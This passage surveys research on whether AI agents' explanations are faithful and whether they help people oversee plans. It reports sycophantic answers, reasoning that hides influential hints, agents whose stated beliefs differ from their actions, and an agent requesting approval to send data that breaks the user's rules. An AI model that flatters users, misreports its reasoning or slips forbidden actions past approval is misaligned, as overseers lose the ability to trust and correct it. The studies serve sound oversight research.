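For inserted words, training raised φ from near zero to 0.536 for Llama3.1-8B and 0.404 for Qwen3-8B. The highest score on the kinds of question used in training was 0.664, for inserted opinions. The test sets contained equal numbers of influential and irrelevant insertions, so a model would score 0.664 if it mentioned 83% of the influential ones and 17% of the others.

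The skill carried over to new sets of questions, where scores reached 0.691, but barely to new kinds of insertion. Llama scored 0.178 on inserted opinions after training on inserted words, but showed no similar transfer from opinions to words, and Qwen showed none in either direction. Ordinary supervised training taught the models to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision, but their explanations still didn't mention the insertion.

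Better explanation may account for only part of the improvement. The researchers labelled each insertion as influential or not before training and never updated the labels, so the models' decisions could have shifted to fit them. The explanations also became shorter, which makes them less likely to mention something irrelevant but leaves out context a reader might need.

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded reasoning that lets another model predict what the answer would be without a hint. If the reasoning failed, the model rewrote it to state the influence openly. They measured the result as

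G = √(share of influential hints detected × share of other hints correctly dismissed).

G increased by about 35 points. On one set of logic questions, the predictor detected 87% of influential hints instead of 12%, with false alarms below 3%. But G should be interpreted carefully because it isn't zero when explanations are uninformative. In the example with 100 altered inputs, a reader who took every mention as a sign of influence would score √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 43%.

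In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat their husband's doughnut and adds that they think it was no big deal. Before training, the model agreed and called the offence minor. After training, its answer was still sycophantic, but a reader could tell. The model wrote that eating the doughnut was inconsiderate and that it would normally condemn it, but that it would adjust its answer to the user's view.

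The training was much less effective outside this setting. For related questions without hints, predictions improved by only about two points, sometimes because the answers had become more consistent rather than the reasoning more informative. Training also helped little with hints against an answer, for which G rose only from 53% to 57% in an experiment with Qwen3-235B, compared with 34% to 72% for hints in favour of one. Hase and Potts found no transfer between training on hints and training on other changes.

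Karvonen and colleagues obtained broader transfer with a narrower task. They measured how thousands of prompt edits affected models' behaviour, then used the results to train the models to say whether a given edit would change what they did. The models improved on conversations from a new source and on hints, which their training had not targeted. However, they did not clearly outperform Claude Opus 4.8, which only read the same transcripts, so they may have learned how such models tend to behave rather than how to inspect themselves. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) offers some evidence of a closer link between a model's explanations and its own behaviour. When further training changed a model's behaviour, its explanations changed to match, although the examples used to teach it to explain stayed the same.

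After such training, a high score on the same test is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a model can learn that mentioning a professor is rewarded when one appears in the prompt. Testing the model on a kind of influence that the training never included is more informative. Cheah and colleagues, and Hase and Potts, found the smallest gains on such tests.

### Which claims the tests can support

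None of these tests was designed to check what an agent expects to happen, and asking the agent isn't enough. In three examples from *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, a model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it. Mouseli and Moayedi found that an agent's answers about the locks depended on different parts of the prompt than its actions did.

Researchers could adapt a text test by editing the parcel robot's reasoning. If the reasoning contains "The key route will take seven minutes", they could change the number to 20. A robot that acts on its stated expectation should then switch to the 14-minute detour.

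| Test | What the agent will do | What it expects to happen | What caused its choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | Yes, in situations like those tested | Only if different expectations would lead to different actions | Weak evidence, because a false reason can predict well |
| Input changes | Only how it responds to the altered factor | No | Whether the factor mattered, but not how |
| Text changes | Yes, if its actions follow the altered text | Yes, if altering the stated expectation changes the action accordingly | Whether the text mattered, but not what it leaves out |
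| Activation changes | Yes, if editing the decoded plan changes the actions to match | Yes, if editing the decoded prediction changes the action accordingly | Yes, for the part of the network that was edited |

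## Do explanations help people understand and judge a plan?

A program can test an explanation against an agent's behaviour without human readers. Studies with people mainly measure whether readers understand the plan, are satisfied with the explanation, trust the agent and make the right decision about the plan. Results can differ between these measures. Most readers of PlanVerb's justified summary understood why the robots took each action, but they were not asked whether the robots should go ahead.

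### Explaining only what surprises people

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent stores its beliefs about the world, its desires (the goals it pursues) and its intentions (the plans it has chosen). Its programmers write a library of plans in advance. Each plan has a trigger, a condition that the agent must believe to be true, and a list of steps, some of which may be smaller plans. The agent therefore stores the reasons for its actions as data that a program can look up.

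Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, describe a kitchen robot that is asked to load the used cups from the table into the dishwasher. The robot is close to the table, but it first goes to the dishwasher and opens it, because it can't open the door while holding cups.

The researchers described six situations like this to 33 people, who each responded to at least three. For every extra point of surprise on a five-point scale, the odds that a person wanted an explanation rose by a factor of 3.3. A one-point increase would therefore raise a 50% chance of wanting one to 77%. Participants also rated, from 1 to 5, how useful different explanations would be.

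| Content of the explanation | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The surprising action | 1.53 |
| The overall goal | 1.59 |
| Many of the robot's current intentions | 3.34 |
| Many of the robot's current beliefs | 3.88 |
| The circumstances behind the action, plus an unnecessary detail | 4.06 |
| The circumstances behind the action | 4.38 |

From these results, the researchers developed two algorithms. The first determines when to explain by keeping, for each action, a set of actions that the person expects to come next. If the robot's next action isn't in the set, the robot explains that action and adds it to the set. The second selects what to say. It collects the conditions of the larger plans that the action belongs to, finds the next step that will change one of those conditions, and returns the conditions with the steps up to that point. In the kitchen, this gives the belief that the dishwasher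 is closed and the intention to open it. The parcel robot could say, "The lab door is locked, so I am going to get the key and unlock it."

Wang and colleagues built a prototype but did not test it with users, and their survey measured what people thought they would find useful rather than what they understood. The rule for when to explain is also crude, because a familiar pair of actions can be surprising in new circumstances. A colleague who has often seen the parcel robot leave for the office would get no explanation on a day when the lab door is open, even though the explanation "The lab door is locked" would reveal the robot's mistake.

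### When a full explanation does worse than none

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, studied how much such an agent should say. His example agent can get coffee from a kitchen if it has a staff card, from Ann's office if she is in, or from a shop if it has money. It picks up its own staff card and goes to the kitchen. Asked why it took its own card, it gives six reasons:

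- It wanted kitchen coffee.
- It had its own card.
- A staff card was available.
- Ann was not in her office.
- It preferred its own card to a colleague's.
- It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

When asked why it took its own card rather than a colleague's, the program answers only that it had its own card and preferred to use it, and leaves out every reason that doesn't bear on that choice. In tests on 1,000 randomly generated sets of goals and plans, contrastive explanations like this one typically stayed about the same length even as the full explanations grew beyond ten reasons.

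Winikoff then analysed responses from 104 people who had read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, in three scenarios each. One group received full explanations, another contrastive ones and a third none. The result depended on the measure:

- **Trust** was higher with contrastive explanations. The median ratings for the two systems were 3.5 and 3.67 out of 5, compared with 3 to 3.2 for full explanations.
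- **Understanding**, as people judged it themselves, was significantly higher with contrastive explanations in only one of the six scenarios.
- **Satisfaction** showed no clear winner. The two groups rated the quality of their explanations about equally. When participants compared both versions directly, they preferred the contrastive one in two scenarios and the full one in two others.

Neither type of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two scenarios, people who had read a full explanation were significantly less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who had read none. Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations lower confidence.

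Contrastive explanations have a different weakness. The program may contrast the action with the wrong alternative. In one scenario, it explained why the robot turned the pancake with a spatula rather than tossing it, but didn't mention that the pancake was ready to turn, which may have been what readers wanted to know.

Winikoff regards both systems as trustworthy, so he counts an increase in trust as an improvement. The study doesn't show whether a short, focused explanation would also raise trust in an agent that was making a mistake.

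### The most informative step first

Most programs that verbalize a plan start with its first step. Persiani and Hellström (2025), in *Informative Communication of Robot Plans*, instead choose the steps that tell the listener most. They score a statement o by how much better it fits the robot's real plan π* than the plans the listener considers possible:

gain(o) = log P(o | π*) − log E[P(o | π)]

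P(o | π) is the probability of the statement under plan π, and E is the average over the listener's possible plans, weighted by how likely the listener thinks each one is.

For example, a visitor may think that the parcel robot has one of four equally likely plans. All four start with a trip to the office, but only the real one ends with the parcel in the lab. For simplicity, a statement has probability 1 under any plan that contains the action it describes and 0 under any other. "I will go to the office" then has a gain of log₂ 1 − log₂ 1 = 0 bits, and "I will put the parcel down in the lab" has a gain of log₂ 1 − log₂ ¼ = 2 bits. An action that isn't in the robot's plan has a gain of minus infinity, so the program never mentions one.

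Ten people tried to work out a simulated warehouse robot's goal from a growing list of its planned steps. They chose from three possible goals, and the plans averaged about nine steps. When the list began with the most informative steps, 85% of guesses were right after a fifth of the plan. Participants needed about half of the plan to do as well when they heard it backwards, and almost all of it when they heard it in the normal order.

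The robot's goal was always to collect two objects and leave by a particular door, and the method usually mentioned those actions first. Stating the goal would probably have worked as well. People in the kitchen survey found the goal almost useless as an explanation, but they had given the robot its goal, whereas the warehouse participants had to guess it. Both results fit the idea behind model reconciliation, that an explanation should supply what the listener is missing.

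### Directions that people follow

The clearest evidence that explanations improve what people do comes from directions written by people. Zhou, Besch and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty*, ran four experiments with 24 maps of a simple dungeon that contained a hidden treasure:

1. Fifty people saw the complete maps and wrote directions for a partner who could see only the nearby squares. This produced 1,200 explanations, with an average of 21 words.
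2. Fifty others rated the helpfulness of three explanations per map, which a program had scored as good, medium and bad.
3. Fifty people searched for the treasure without directions.
4. Another 150 people searched with one of the three explanations for each map.

To score an explanation, a language model translated it into two kinds of guidance, namely which move to prefer on each square and how promising each square is. A planning program with the same limited view then used this guidance to look for the treasure. If it got stuck, it asked the language model for a new translation. The score was

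U = −αR − βL + γS,

where R is the average number of translations it needed, L is the length of its shortest successful path and S is the share of attempts that reached the treasure. The weights α, β and γ set the importance of each part.

People did better with higher-scoring directions. Directions shortened their paths by 7.7 steps on average, and each increase in quality, from bad to medium or from medium to good, shortened them by about 3.7 steps. The evidence for the effect of quality is stronger than the evidence for the effect of having directions at all, because each person in the fourth experiment received directions of all three qualities, while the people who searched without directions were a separate group. People also rated higher-scoring directions as more helpful, so satisfaction and performance rose together in this task.

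People took 25 steps on average when the directions included actions, such as "go up twice", and 34 when they didn't. On difficult maps, people gave higher ratings to directions that also described where the treasure was. Knowing the location can help someone who has taken a wrong turn and can no longer follow the listed moves.

The program was not a perfect substitute for a human reader. It usually couldn't follow 15 explanations that people rated highly. These were long, averaging 35 words, and often counted steps. It did well with 19 others that people rated lower, which were typically short and mentioned a landmark. A robot that used such a program to choose its wording could therefore reject text that people would like.

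These readers wanted to follow the directions and had no particular reason to doubt them. Someone approving an agent's plan must also consider whether it is wrong.

### Approving a plan before it runs

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an assistant that wrote a plan and then carried it out in a simulation. The assistant was based on GPT-3.5, now an old model. The six tasks ranged from setting an alarm to paying a credit card bill, and the initial plans were correct for three tasks and flawed for the other three. About half of the participants could edit the plans, and all participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome.

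Among people who couldn't edit the plans, 79% to 97% trusted the flawed ones and 81% to 97% trusted the correct ones, depending on the task and on whether they could supervise the execution. Their trust therefore hardly depended on the plan's quality.

The flaw was most damaging in a task with two currency transactions. The plan looked fine as a description of what the user wanted, but it put both transactions into one step. The software turned each step into a single action, so it missed one of them. A tutorial had explained the format, but at least 80% of the people who couldn't edit this plan still trusted it, and it failed every time.

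In other tasks, trusting a flawed plan was not necessarily a mistake. The flawed credit card plan led to the correct result in 78% of the fully automatic runs. The correct plan for a trip to Japan did so in only 6%, because the assistant usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. He and colleagues counted trust as justified if the plan was flawless, regardless of whether it would work.

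Letting people edit the plans brought small gains and some harm. It raised the success rate on the currency task from 0% to between 10% and 13%, but it lowered the average quality of all three correct plans and reduced success on the alarm task from around 92% to around 79%. People who could edit reported more mental effort and less confidence, and they were no better at telling good plans from bad ones. Supervising the execution helped more in the travel task, where it raised success from 6% to 23% for people who couldn't edit the plan.

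A newer study also found that people usually don't change the plan an agent proposes. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026), 24 people created or analysed spreadsheets with an AI agent, once with a planning stage and once without. In the planning stage, the agent asked questions and then presented a plan of up to seven sentences. Participants answered 88 of its 99 questions, but only ten participants changed the first plan it proposed. They expressed 37% of their new requirements when answering questions and 7% after seeing the plan.

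Participants preferred working with the planning stage on almost every measure, although the finished spreadsheets were much the same. The questions seem to have helped people more than the plan did. However, many participants may have been right to accept the plan as it was, because Kumar and colleagues did not plant any errors in it.

Professional programmers may put more work into plans. Developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) said that settling the design early is better than changing code later. One developer writes part of the code by hand when the agent's plan keeps missing the point.

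### More confidence, but not more accuracy

Checking an agent's work can make people confident in a wrong judgment. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They ran tests and inspected the output, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same for every task, but their success in finding defects varied widely.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports that people also missed errors when they reviewed a list of an agent's steps. Summaries shortened the list but could hide mistakes. A redesigned display increased users' confidence, especially when they were wrong, possibly because it showed a green checkmark for each requirement the agent had supposedly met.

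Explanations can make people more confident in their decisions without making those decisions more accurate. In an experiment from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered 37.0% of questions correctly by themselves and 49.8% after seeing an AI's answer. When they also saw an explanation, their confidence rose but their accuracy was 48.8%.

This is a particular problem when people know something the AI doesn't. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) tested such a case and told participants what information the AI lacked. They agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with extensive reasoning. If the parcel robot's reasoning sounds sensible, a colleague who knows that the key is needed elsewhere may be less likely to object to the plan.

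In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) looked for a kind of explanation that helps people reject wrong answers. Participants judged an AI's answers to difficult science and maths problems. Half of the answers were wrong.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
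| The model's full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that text | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

The researchers conclude that reasoning texts persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Their figures don't support this for the full text, which increased acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. Presenting arguments on both sides reduced acceptance of wrong answers the most, but overall accuracy was 60.4%, the same as with the full text. Each group had only 25 people, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

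Participants' satisfaction with an explanation was a poor indicator of whether it showed how the AI had reached its answer. They said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer in 83% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the model's own reasoning text, even though a different model had written the argument after the answer was produced.

The parcel robot could present its plan in a similar way, although Palod and colleagues did not test plans. It could say that the key route takes half as long as the loading bay route, but that nobody else can use the key in the meantime.

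### Showing what an approval will lead to

Many agents ask for approval of single actions instead of a whole plan, and an action can look harmless if the reader doesn't know what came before. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants to send an auditor only the totals of some invoices. The agent copies the individual invoice rows into a file, and several steps later asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable, so the user can't tell from the request that the file contains the individual rows.

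The researchers had 80 people make 960 decisions about such requests, half of which broke the user's rules. Each person saw one of four displays.

| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's rules and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
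| The same facts, with a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Here, understanding and correct decisions improved together. Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts, which took them more time and effort to use. Stating the consequence, for example that the file contains individual invoice rows, may have helped further. It may also have made no difference, since its effect on unsafe approvals after statistical adjustment ranged from 19.7 percentage points fewer to 3.8 more. It didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of the two fullest displays.

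These statements came from a record of what the agent had done, not from the agent's own account. Such records are not yet common. Only 20% of the developers studied in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) logged or audited their agents' actions. The paper suggests that agents could confirm the goal and scope with the user before starting, rather than only asking about individual actions.
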